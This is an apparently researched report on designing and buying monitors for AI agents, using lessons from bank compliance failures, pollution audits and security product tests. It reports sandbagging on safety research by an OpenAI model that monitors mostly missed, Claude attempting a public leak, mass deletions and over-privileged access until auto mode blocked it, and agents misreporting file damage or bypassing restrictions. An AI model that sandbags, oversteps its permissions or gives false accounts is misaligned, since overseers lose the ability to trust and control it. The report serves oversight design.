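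### Monitors that AI developers run on their own agents

AI developers' monitors still miss important behaviour, even though developers know their own models better than any customer does. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as improving AI capabilities.

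Rein and Kaufman tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents for three weeks with deep access and found several ways an agent could avoid it. Some of the gaps were in coverage. When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on its interpretability team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

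A commercial product usually can't read a model's internal activity, because the buyer accesses the model through the developer's service. It is therefore unlikely to do better than OpenAI's monitors at noticing an agent that quietly does poor work. Suppose an agent has to check 500 supplier statements against the company's accounts but skims most of them. Every action it takes is permitted and its log looks normal, so someone would have to redo part of the work to discover the problem.

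Limited access to the agent matters less when a monitor is judging whether an action is allowed. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages and tool results from auto mode's check, partly because including them made the check worse at spotting overreach. When Yang and colleagues gave a range of models the results of earlier tool calls, the miss rate rose from 58% to 62%. When the models were also told the limits on what the agent could touch, adding those results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The buyer knows those limits, such as which suppliers it has approved and who may change their bank details. A product that uses this knowledge could judge a payment better than a developer's general-purpose monitor, even if it can't tell when the agent is holding back.

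### Incidents with a monitor in place

Public accounts of real incidents involving monitored agents are rare, and the most detailed come from Anthropic. It describes three internal cases in which auto mode blocked Claude. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In the third, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control.

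The monitor stopped the action in time in all three cases. After the attempted leak, it asked the user what to do next. Anthropic says that in each case Claude either found a safer way or checked with the user. Auto mode therefore prevented real harm, unless another control would have stopped these actions. No benchmark can demonstrate that. But Anthropic chose the examples and published no matching list of incidents that auto mode missed.

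The covert underperformance at OpenAI is the clearest public example of the opposite result. Monitors were in place but mostly didn't flag the behaviour. Employees noticed it themselves, and OpenAI then measured it and published its findings.

No independent public account of an incident appears to establish whether a separately purchased monitoring product raised an alert, who read it and what that person did. The products are new and companies have little reason to publicise near misses, so the lack of such accounts is not evidence that the products fail. The failures at U.S. Bank, TD Bank and Citigroup are known in detail because regulators and prosecutors could demand internal records and publish their findings.

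## How agents differ from bank customers and what designs follow

There is little direct evidence about purchased monitors, so the main reason to expect them to fail is the banks' record. That record is a good guide only where agent monitoring shares the conditions that led to the banks' failures.

### The argument from banking

The argument that agent monitoring will go the same way has four premises:

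1. Harm is rare among the events that the software checks.
2. Whoever runs the monitoring suffers more for a missed case than for a false alarm.
3. The buyer wants proof that it monitors more than it wants to detect anything.
4. Nobody finds out whether most of the decisions were right.

When all four conditions hold, most alerts are false, staff escalate weak ones to protect themselves, managers save money by limiting the rest, and little evidence turns up to prove anyone wrong.

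Serious harm by agents is probably rare too, but a company can partly control how often it happens because it decides what its agents may do, whereas a bank has little control over what its customers attempt. Ordinary mistakes by agents are common. The desktop agent in the CURA experiment failed about one task in five, so monitoring for failed tasks is much easier than monitoring for fraud.

A missed problem usually harms a company more than a false alarm, so even a company that weighs the two carefully may end up escalating nearly everything. Turan set the penalty for letting through an action that a person should block at 50 times the penalty for a false alarm. At that ratio, his guard had the lowest total penalty when it sent almost every action to a person. He chose the ratio himself, and a lower one would favour fewer escalations.

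Companies can also make false alarms less disruptive by having the agent try a safer approach, which a bank can't do with a suspected money launderer. When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason to Claude, which usually finds another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm typically leads to just one retry.

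The premise about proof fits some buyers better than others. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 95% of the British firms that screened their customers had found no genuine match with a sanctioned person since 2022. Such a firm can't tell from experience whether its software works, and it is mostly paying for the ability to show that it looked. A company whose agent pays a fraudulent invoice loses its own money, so it has a reason to want real detection. If the agent leaks a customer list or unfairly rejects job applicants, most of the harm falls on other people, so the company's position is closer to a bank's.

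Companies do learn the outcome of many agent errors. Among the public reports of mishandled files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, noticed it later in 10%, and remained unaware in 8%. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people can't report what they haven't noticed. In the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

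The banks' record is therefore a good guide to agents that can quietly harm outsiders and a weaker one to agents that spend the company's own money.

### What makes agents easier or harder to monitor

A bank sees a customer's deposit but not the plan behind it. A company can record nearly every step its agent takes, rerun a case under a different rule, and insert a test. It can also remove one of the agent's permissions and hold or reverse many of its actions.

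Agents act faster than people can review. A million actions a day is nearly 12 a second, while a reviewer who spends five minutes on each alert gets through 96 in an eight-hour day.

An alert may also come too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and marked the stretch between an agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm. The median stretch was two messages when an attacker hid instructions in something the agent read, and ten when a user split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

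In one of the transcripts, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alert at message 71 would be correct but too late to stop the theft. On the split requests, all 17 monitors tested were poor at raising the first alert within the right stretch, although some were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. A language model wrote much of the transcripts, so the stretches in real attacks may be longer or shorter.

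An agent's behaviour can also change overnight if its developer updates the underlying model, while a bank's customers rarely all change at once.

Finally, an agent and its monitor may have the same blind spots. *SEAM* (2026) gave agents harmful tasks on a computer, then separately showed the same model the same view and asked whether to stop or proceed. Across five set-ups, the model's answer was "stop" on 62–97% of all the harmful tasks, but on only 53–88% of those the agent carried out, a drop of 5 to 9 percentage points in each set-up. A monitor built on the agent's own model would therefore catch many of its harmful actions, but a smaller share than a test on all harmful tasks would suggest.

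### Hard limits on irreversible actions

If a company makes an agent's worst actions impossible, nobody has to review alerts in time to stop them. This matters most for irreversible harm. In the reports of mishandled files with a known outcome, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair.

Suppose the payment agent may pay only approved suppliers, using the bank details on file, and only up to twice each supplier's usual amount. A person would then have to approve the R96,000 invoice from a supplier that normally bills R12,000, and even one for R45,000. If 200 payments a day fall outside the limits, two or three reviewers can check them all without software to predict which are fraudulent.

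Many other actions can go ahead provisionally. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less. A company can similarly hold each payment to a new account for a day while a clerk phones the supplier.

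The limit has to apply to the result, because an agent may reach the same result another way. In 77 of the 290 file reports, an agent or attacker could get around a restriction on the agent's ordinary tools by running a command instead. A rule that blocks the usual delete command doesn't stop a short Python program from deleting the same file. If the payment agent has its own bank account with R200,000 and no overdraft, the company can't lose more than that from the account between top-ups, whichever tool the agent uses.

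A balance also limits the total of many small payments, which approving each one separately doesn't do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result, and that reviewers with a full log will see this only if they are willing to piece the steps together. It recommends that an approval request restate what the user wanted and show the combined effect of the steps along with the exact action.

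Hard limits cause delays. Suppliers wait for legitimate payments, and someone has to handle the exceptions. That creates pressure to replace a limit with a request for approval, which is a much weaker control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested.

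| How the assistant got permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Share approved when the assistant asked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant decided on every action | 60% | 40% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 54% | 46% |
| The participant set rules in advance: "allow", "ask" or "never" | 40% | 67% |

Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for 16. They then approved most of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked, yet felt as much in control as the other participants. Writing rules may have made them less careful, although the study wasn't designed to test that. The actions were imaginary, and the difference from the model's checks was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

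A hard limit can become a formality in the same way if every manager can override it or the list of exceptions grows until it blocks nothing. Anthropic makes overrides awkward for some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Auto mode is designed never to approve these actions, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Alert budgets tied to reviewers' capacity

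For actions that still need judgment, a company can start from the number of alerts its staff can read carefully, since tired reviewers miss more. Three reviewers who spend five minutes on each alert can handle 288 in an eight-hour day. If about 50 of those are set aside for the random reviews and planted tests described below, roughly 240 remain for alerts. With a million actions a day, the monitor's false-positive rate can then be at most about 0.02%.

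The budget has to specify whether it counts tool calls or whole runs. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor set to flag 5% of an agent's tool calls. Since a run contains many calls, 59% of runs had at least one flag. A 5% rate may be manageable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but if a flag halts the agent, more than half of the runs stop.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends fixing the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and choosing the threshold that catches the most real problems without exceeding it. Researchers often report a score averaged over every possible threshold, which doesn't measure how the monitor performs at the one threshold a buyer will use. A limit on the overall rate can also hide a department whose agents cause far more false alarms than the rest.

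Companies can reduce computing costs in a similar way. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) used checks that need little computing to decide which actions a language model should inspect. This cut the amount of text the model processed by 69% and reduced false alarms from 8 to 4 in 68 safe runs, but the system caught 59 of 81 unsafe runs instead of 66. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the seven extra misses would cause.

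The company also needs a rule for days when alerts exceed the budget. Boston and colleagues sort findings by severity. A person must review critical findings before anyone relies on the result, while marginal ones are sampled periodically. For payments, a large transfer would wait in the queue overnight, while a R200 purchase would go through and might be sampled later.

A company that sets a review budget knowingly leaves some suspicious actions unread. This differs from U.S. Bank's alert caps only if the company keeps testing the actions that fall outside the budget and hires more reviewers when the results are bad. U.S. Bank stopped doing such tests.

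Budgets can also turn into speed targets. The FCA describes analysts at one bank who, under pressure to meet internal targets, skipped mandatory escalation steps and processed salary payments linked to a sanctioned person's ships. A manager who looked only at the number of closed alerts could have thought the team was doing well.

### Reconciling the agent inventory

Limits and budgets apply only to agents the company knows about. Unregistered agents usually still leave traces. Those that use a commercial model generate charges, and those that reach company systems need some kind of login.

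Each month, the company can compare the monitor's inventory with bills from AI providers, employees' expense claims, and the list of active keys and accounts. If a provider bills for 12 million model calls and the monitor logged 9 million, a quarter of the calls are unaccounted for, and the company can use the keys that made them to look for the source. It can check actions the same way, by matching the payments on its bank statement against the agent's log to find any that the agent made through another route.

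The FCA found that a failed data feed at another bank had left a set of transactions unscreened for an extended period. The bank discovered this only in a later internal review. As at Metro Bank, regularly comparing totals might have exposed the gap.

Reconciliation needs little software, but it takes patient work from people in finance and IT who may not know each other's systems. It can also miss agents. A model running on the company's own computers generates no provider bill, an agent bundled with other software may not appear as a separate charge, and several agents can share one key.

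The comparison turns into paperwork when someone signs it every month without explaining the differences. An entry marked "known discrepancy" can stay in a spreadsheet for years. A company can prevent this by setting a date by which each unexplained key must have an owner, and switching off any key that nobody has claimed by then. This will occasionally break something useful, but it also helps the company find the key's owner quickly.

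### Random review of cleared actions

A company can estimate how many harmful actions its monitor misses by thoroughly examining a random sample of the actions it cleared. Suppose the monitor clears 1,000,000 actions, and reviewers examine 1,000 of them and find that 5, or 0.5%, are harmful. The best estimate is then that the monitor missed about 5,000 harmful actions.

The uncertainty is large because the estimate depends on only five cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, or roughly 1,600 to 11,600 missed actions. Reviewer errors add further uncertainty. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful actions in the sample, the best estimate rises to 6,250.

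U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests could not have supported such an estimate, because they covered only events that nearly triggered an alert. Suppose 10,000 of the million cleared actions score just under the threshold. If reviewers examine 1,000 of those and find 50 harmful, they can estimate that about 500 of the 10,000 are harmful. Applying the same 5% to all the cleared actions would give 50,000, which is probably far too high because suspicious actions cluster near the threshold. Assuming the other 990,000 are harmless would leave out every harmful action that the software scored as normal, such as a fraudulent invoice for the usual amount.

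The sample contains no information about those 990,000 actions, and making it larger doesn't help. Australia's auditing standards board, AUASB, rules out this mistake by requiring auditors to select a sample so that every item has a chance of selection. Testing near the threshold is still the right way to decide whether to lower it slightly.

Random review works poorly for very rare harm. If reviewers find nothing harmful in a sample of 1,000 actions, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of all actions were harmful, which could still mean nearly 3,000 in a million. In the running example, the monitor misses one harmful action a day among almost a million. A random daily sample of 1,000 would include one of these missed actions about once every 1,000 days.

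When failures are common, a few reviews are enough to find one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of items would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

A random sample of all cases can also hide a small group with a high failure rate. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system that fails in about 2% of cases overall but in 15% of cases in a group that makes up 2% of its work. If the limit is 5%, an audit of 400 random cases passes this system 80% of the time. An audit of 1,600 passes it almost every time, because the larger sample estimates the low overall rate more precisely. To check the group, auditors need 312 cases from it, which they can draw directly or find by examining about 15,600 random cases.

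A company should therefore sample a larger share of the actions that move money or change permissions than of other actions, and correct for this when it estimates the total. At five minutes each, 1,000 reviews take about 83 hours and cost about $4,200 at $50 an hour.

Reviewing sampled actions can easily become a formality, because nearly all of them are harmless. A reviewer who has seen 600 harmless actions may only glance at the next 400, and everyone will welcome a report of no findings. Mixing in a few cases with known answers shows whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

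### Planted tests

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted threats. Software projects images of guns or bombs onto X-ray pictures of real luggage and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these fictional threats. Under EU rules, screeners whose score falls too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

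A company could test an agent monitor by planting copies of ordinary payment requests with the supplier's bank account changed. If the monitor missed 5% of such cases, its chance of catching 59 in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If it catches all 59, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate on such cases is under 5%. If the monitor misses one, the company needs 93 cases to make the same claim, and if it misses two, 124. To show a miss rate under 1% with the same confidence, the company needs 299 cases without a miss.

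These figures hold only for cases like the planted ones, so a monitor that catches every changed bank account may still miss a leaked customer list.

The company can insert a test case before the monitor, which tests the software and reviewers together, or directly into the review queue, which tests only the reviewers. Either way, it can add the false request after the agent has finished its own work, so the agent can't recognise the test and behave better. However, the company then learns nothing about what the agent would have done.

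Testing people and software on the same cases shows what each contributes. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the testers rejected only 6 dangerous commands that the software had allowed. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the software alone.

Planted tests can also make reviewers better at finding real problems. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T was present in 10% of the real trials. When the researchers added trials that contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the real trials without raising more false alarms.

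The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the extra trials. A company that plants only false invoices may therefore train its reviewers to spot little else. Reviewing agents' actions is also very different from looking for letters, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Banks can plant some tests too, and since 2022 their regulator, the FCA, has done it for them. According to the trade body UK Finance, the FCA gives firms synthetic data to run through their sanctions screening software. In these tests, 90% of alerts for exact names identified the right party, compared with 75% for slightly altered names. These figures appear to be shares of alerts, so they would leave out names that raised no alert. The tests also showed that some systems skipped one-word names by default,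 and that some very long names exceeded the character limit and failed without an alert. Several firms had to ask their vendor to explain these failures.

Laundering is harder to imitate than a name, because the pattern of transactions has to look natural. FCA (2026), a report on synthetic data for testing anti-money laundering tools, lists balancing realism and privacy as one of the challenges. Companies that run agents have an easier task, since they can copy their own logs and change one detail.

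Reviewing 59 cases takes only about five hours. Most of the effort goes into designing realistic cases and making sure that no test payment leaves the company and no one phones a real supplier about a test.

Unrealistic tests are the main danger. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for images projected onto bags. Screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons, which would raise their scores without making anyone safer.

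For agents, the equivalent is a set of 59 cases that the company reuses every quarter. Reviewers learn to recognise the supplier's name, and a vendor that knows the cases can adjust its software to them. Someone outside the monitoring team should write new cases and keep the answers secret, and the contract should allow this without notifying the vendor.

### Recording outcomes and changing the rules

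A company has to use the missed cases it finds. For each reviewed action, it can record what the software decided, what the reviewer decided and, some weeks later, what happened. A supplier may have confirmed the payment, complained that it never arrived, or denied sending the invoice. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses models to find unknown failures from users' responses. A company could similarly search for payments that an employee later reversed.

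One bank in the FCA's review used the outcome of one alert to find a transaction it had missed. The alert, on a repeat payment, revealed that controlled goods were going to Russia. The bank then searched its past transactions and found a similar one that had passed because a logistics company in a third country hid the destination. It added that company to its internal sanctions list, so the next such payment should raise an alert.

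Knowing why a monitor failed doesn't always lead to a fix. Anthropic examined the actions that auto mode wrongly allowed and found that in most cases it had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" proposed code changes hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

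A fix can also break something that worked. Anthropic strengthened auto mode after Apollo Research's tests. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Companies should therefore keep old cases and rerun them after every change to the rules or the underlying model.

Outcomes can also show that an agent has become worse after an update, but slowly. *Conformance as a Distribution* simulated a statistical alarm on a stream of tasks whose failure rate suddenly rose from 2%. When the rate rose to 20%, the alarm always went off, after 55 tasks on average. When the rate rose to 8%, the alarm went off within 1,000 tasks in only 45% of the simulations, after 490 tasks on average in those cases. A company that waits for such an alarm may run an agent that fails four times as often as before for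 months, so it is better to repeat the planted tests before an update goes live.

Following up on outcomes takes staff time long after an alert has stopped feeling urgent. The company also has to store detailed logs, which may contain bank details and customer messages worth stealing. And if it records outcomes only for actions the monitor flagged, the monitor will improve only at catching the kinds of actions it already catches, so results from the random reviews have to be added to the same record.

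Recording outcomes becomes a ritual when a form has a compulsory "lessons learned" box and reviewers type "reminded staff". The company can check whether the lessons changed anything by picking an old incident at random and replaying it in a test environment under the current rules. If the R96,000 payment goes through again, for example, the lessons from that incident changed nothing.

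## How to buy monitoring that works

Planted tests, random reviews and threshold changes need some cooperation from the vendor, so a company has to ask for them before it signs a contract. Vendors will offer them readily only if buyers reward products that catch more, and buyers of security software have seldom been able to tell which products do.

### Why good monitors are hard to sell

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how bad used cars can drive good ones off the market. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad one, or "lemon", but the buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer the price of an average car. Owners of the best cars refuse to sell at that price, so average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

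Suppose that a good monitor is worth $100,000 a year to a buyer and costs its vendor $80,000 to provide, while a poor one is worth $30,000 and costs $20,000. If half the products are good and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $65,000. The vendor of the good monitor loses money at that price, so it leaves the market or cuts quality. It can stay only if buyers believe that a large enough share of products, q, are good:

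100q + 30(1 − q) ≥ 80

That requires q to be at least 71%.

*A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) applied Akerlof's argument about used cars to computer security. Schneier, a security specialist, wrote that even he couldn't tell whether one company's encrypted USB stick was better than another's. A poor monitor is harder to spot than a bad car, because the car breaks down, while a monitor that misses a fraud raises no alert. A poor monitor can therefore keep its good reputation for years.

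Many buyers do little to check whether a tool works. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) draws on a consultant's interviews with more than 100 security chiefs, vendors and other experts, 90% of whom thought that security technology worked less well than it should. One technology chief guessed that 80% of organisations never investigate whether a tool does its job, because they only want to meet a compliance objective. He guessed that 1% test tools fully. Other interviewees broadly agreed, but nobody measured these shares, and a security vendor paid for the consultant's time. More than half of the security chiefs relied on advice from their peers. If the technology chief's guess is right, most of those peers hadn't tested the product either.

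The person who chooses the product often loses little when it fails. A compliance manager who needs evidence for an auditor gets it as soon as the company installs the software, but if the software misses a false invoice, the finance department loses the money. The company can correct this by giving the head of finance a veto over the purchase, though that won't help when the agent harms people outside the company.

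Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, objects that Akerlof's model doesn't fit security because the sellers don't know how good their products are either. An owner can check that a burglar alarm beeps, but not that it will stop burglars, who look for gaps the test missed. Grigg argues that buyers, lacking better information, copy one another and call the result best practice.

If vendors know their miss rates, buyers can press them to disclose the figures or offer a warranty. Otherwise, someone has to measure the rates by testing. Vendors of agent monitors probably know their miss rates only in part, since they can run benchmarks but learn little about what they miss at each customer. Testing is also more informative for agents than for burglar alarms, because many harmful actions are an agent's own mistakes, which, unlike burglars, don't adapt to the test. Warranties have helped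 only a little so far. *Cyber warranties*, a study of 15 warranties for security products, found that they transferred little risk to the vendor, although their exclusions revealed what the products couldn't do.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to get honest checks comes from a two-year experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing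 readings.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one under the old system. In the other, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy, as measured by these repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

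| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

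The plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few very high readings count for less.

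The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Over a longer period, the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

The team that runs a company's payment agent is in the position of the plant, and the monitor is its auditor. If the team chooses and pays for the monitor, it has a reason to prefer one that seldom interrupts its work. The company can instead pay from a central budget, let finance or internal audit choose the product, and have someone else recheck a sample of the results. A buyer that wants a laboratory's opinion should hire the laboratory directly, for a flat fee, rather than rely on a report the vendor commissioned.

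Random assignment is harder to copy when choosing a monitor, because the monitor has to fit the buyer's systems and is expensive to replace. It would work better for choosing the laboratories that test the products. A trade association could collect money from its members and randomly assign a laboratory to each product.

Monitoring software is also harder to back-check than smoke readings. Engineers could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure again, but a company can't recheck a fraud that nobody knows about, so it has to insert test cases of its own. The plants cleaned up because the regulator could punish them, and honest test results will likewise improve monitors only if buyers drop the products that fail.

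### Lessons from independent product tests

MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the best-known tests of security products. It imitates the methods of real attack groups and records what each product detects. Vendors take part voluntarily, and they paid for at least one earlier round, according to a press release on CIO Influence.

MITRE doesn't rank the products, so vendors have drawn up their own rankings. Five vendors had perfect visibility scores in 2023, according to eSecurity Planet (2023). SC Media's *MITRE ATT&CK evaluations results bared* reports that several advertised 100% detection and protection after the 2025 round. Forrester analyst Allie Mellen warned buyers not to trust such claims. SecurityWeek quotes her as saying that these vendors were probably showing only the results that suited them, or using settings no real customer could tolerate. A perfect detection score also means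 little without a count of false alarms, so MITRE gave more weight to precise alerts in 2025.

Vendors can also withdraw from the MITRE evaluations. The number taking part fell from 30 in 2022 to 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all left in 2025, saying that they needed the resources elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) points out that Microsoft had used its earlier ranking in its marketing. Palo Alto Networks cited its past scores of 100% when it announced its withdrawal. The withdrawals left these companies' customers without a current result, though they aren't evidence that the companies expected to fail, since all three had done well before.

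Independent tests are still worth having, because products that look alike in advertisements can perform very differently. SecureIQLab (2026), a testing company, ran more than 4,500 attacks against 12 cloud firewalls on identical set-ups, and the firewalls' scores ranged from 36.3% to 98.5%. NSS Labs doesn't tell vendors in advance which attacks it will use, according to its *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection*.

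Laboratories have begun preparing similar tests for AI. NSS Labs (2026) released a method for testing AI protection systems in April, and SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* defines 32 test scenarios. The most useful rules for buyers are in AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from an association of security vendors and testers. It advises testers to confirm first that an attack succeeds with the product switched off. If the agent's own model refuses the attacker's instructions, the product gets no credit. The draft also advises testers to measure false alarms and to keep separate counts of the harmful actions a product prevented and those it only detected.

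All three documents concentrate on attacks, so they have the same gap as AIUC-1. A monitor could do well in laboratory tests and still let the R96,000 invoice through.

### What American bank supervisors expect

Banks have long bought models whose workings they can't fully inspect. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes how to manage them. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other American regulators on 17 April. It replaced SR 11-7, which had applied since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

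Under the guidance, a bank should validate a vendor's model even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The bank should learn how the model works, what data the vendor developed it on and how well it performs, and then keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get the model changed. U.S. Bank's validation would have failed for lack of independence alone, because the system's own manager wrote it for a colleague to sign.

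These expectations come from guidance meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which a footnote calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It excludes simple fixed rules too. It would probably cover a conventional statistical model that scores an agent's payments, but not a language model that scores the same payments, although the language model's reasoning is harder to inspect. The footnote leaves each bank to set controls for such tools through its own risk management. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

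The guidance doesn't list any contract terms, so buyers have to work out which rights they need to carry out this kind of validation.

### Buying a monitor for the payment agent

The company that runs the payment agent can start by listing the harms it wants to prevent, the likely cost of each, and who would bear that cost. The harms might include paying a false invoice, paying a real one twice, and changing a supplier's bank details because of an email from a hijacked account. For each harm, the company should also write down what must happen to prevent it and by when, such as holding the R96,000 payment before it leaves the bank.

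The company can then run a blind trial on its own records. It might take 2,000 past payments that it is confident were legitimate, replace the bank details with fictional ones, and add 100 false invoices that represent the harms on its list. Each vendor receives the same records without being told which invoices are false. As AMTSO's draft suggests, the company should also give the false invoices to the agent with no monitor, to see whether the agent refuses any of them on its own. A product that uses a language model as a judge should process the records several times, because its verdicts may vary.

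Suppose three products take part. The agent makes 4,000 payments a month, and criminals attempt two frauds a month worth $5,000 each. A reviewer who costs $50 an hour needs 15 minutes to check an alert. For simplicity, assume reviewers stop every fraud a product flags.

| | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False invoices flagged | 96% | 91% | 62% |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 15% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
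| Monthly licence | $1,000 | $2,000 | $500 |
| Monthly cost of checking false alarms | $7,500 | $750 | $100 |
| Expected monthly loss from missed fraud | $400 | $900 | $3,800 |
| Total monthly cost | $8,900 | $3,650 | $4,400 |

Product B has the most expensive licence but the lowest overall cost at the level of fraud the company faces. Product C would be cheaper if attempted fraud were below about $7,400 a month, and Product A would be the best choice only if it were above $115,000 a month.

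The company should set its acceptance levels before it sees the results, so nobody can adjust them to favour a vendor. It might require a product to flag at least 90% of the false invoices and no more than 2% of legitimate payments. Each serious harm needs its own minimum, because otherwise a product could miss changes to bank details and still pass by catching every duplicate invoice. With only 100 false invoices, Product B's true recall could be from about 84% to 95%, so a company that must be sure of 90% has to plant more false invoices.

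The reviewers' time belongs in the same budget as the licence. If the IT department pays for the software and finance pays for the reviewers, IT will prefer Product A because its licence costs half as much as Product B's. Finance will then have to find 150 hours a month for false alarms and will soon ask for fewer alerts, which is how U.S. Bank ended up with its alert caps. A purchase request for Product B should include the 15 hours a month its false alarms take and name the person who will review them.

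The contract should give the company these rights:

| Right | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|
| Copies of the raw logs | Compare them with its bank statements, and investigate a loss without the vendor's help |
| Access to thresholds, caps and muting rules | Find settings that hide alerts |
| Testing by outsiders, without notice | Plant cases, and share the results with other buyers |
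| Notice of changes to rules, instructions or the underlying model | Repeat the trial before a change goes live |
| Exit without penalty if the product falls below the acceptance levels | Replace the product and take its records along |

### How vendors would game a simple bonus

A bonus for few alerts would reward Product C more than Product B, and it would be largest for a product that never raised an alert. The vendor could get it without breaking any promise, by raising the threshold a little or muting repeated alerts. A bonus for catches alone would favour Product A, and it would be largest for a product that flagged every payment.

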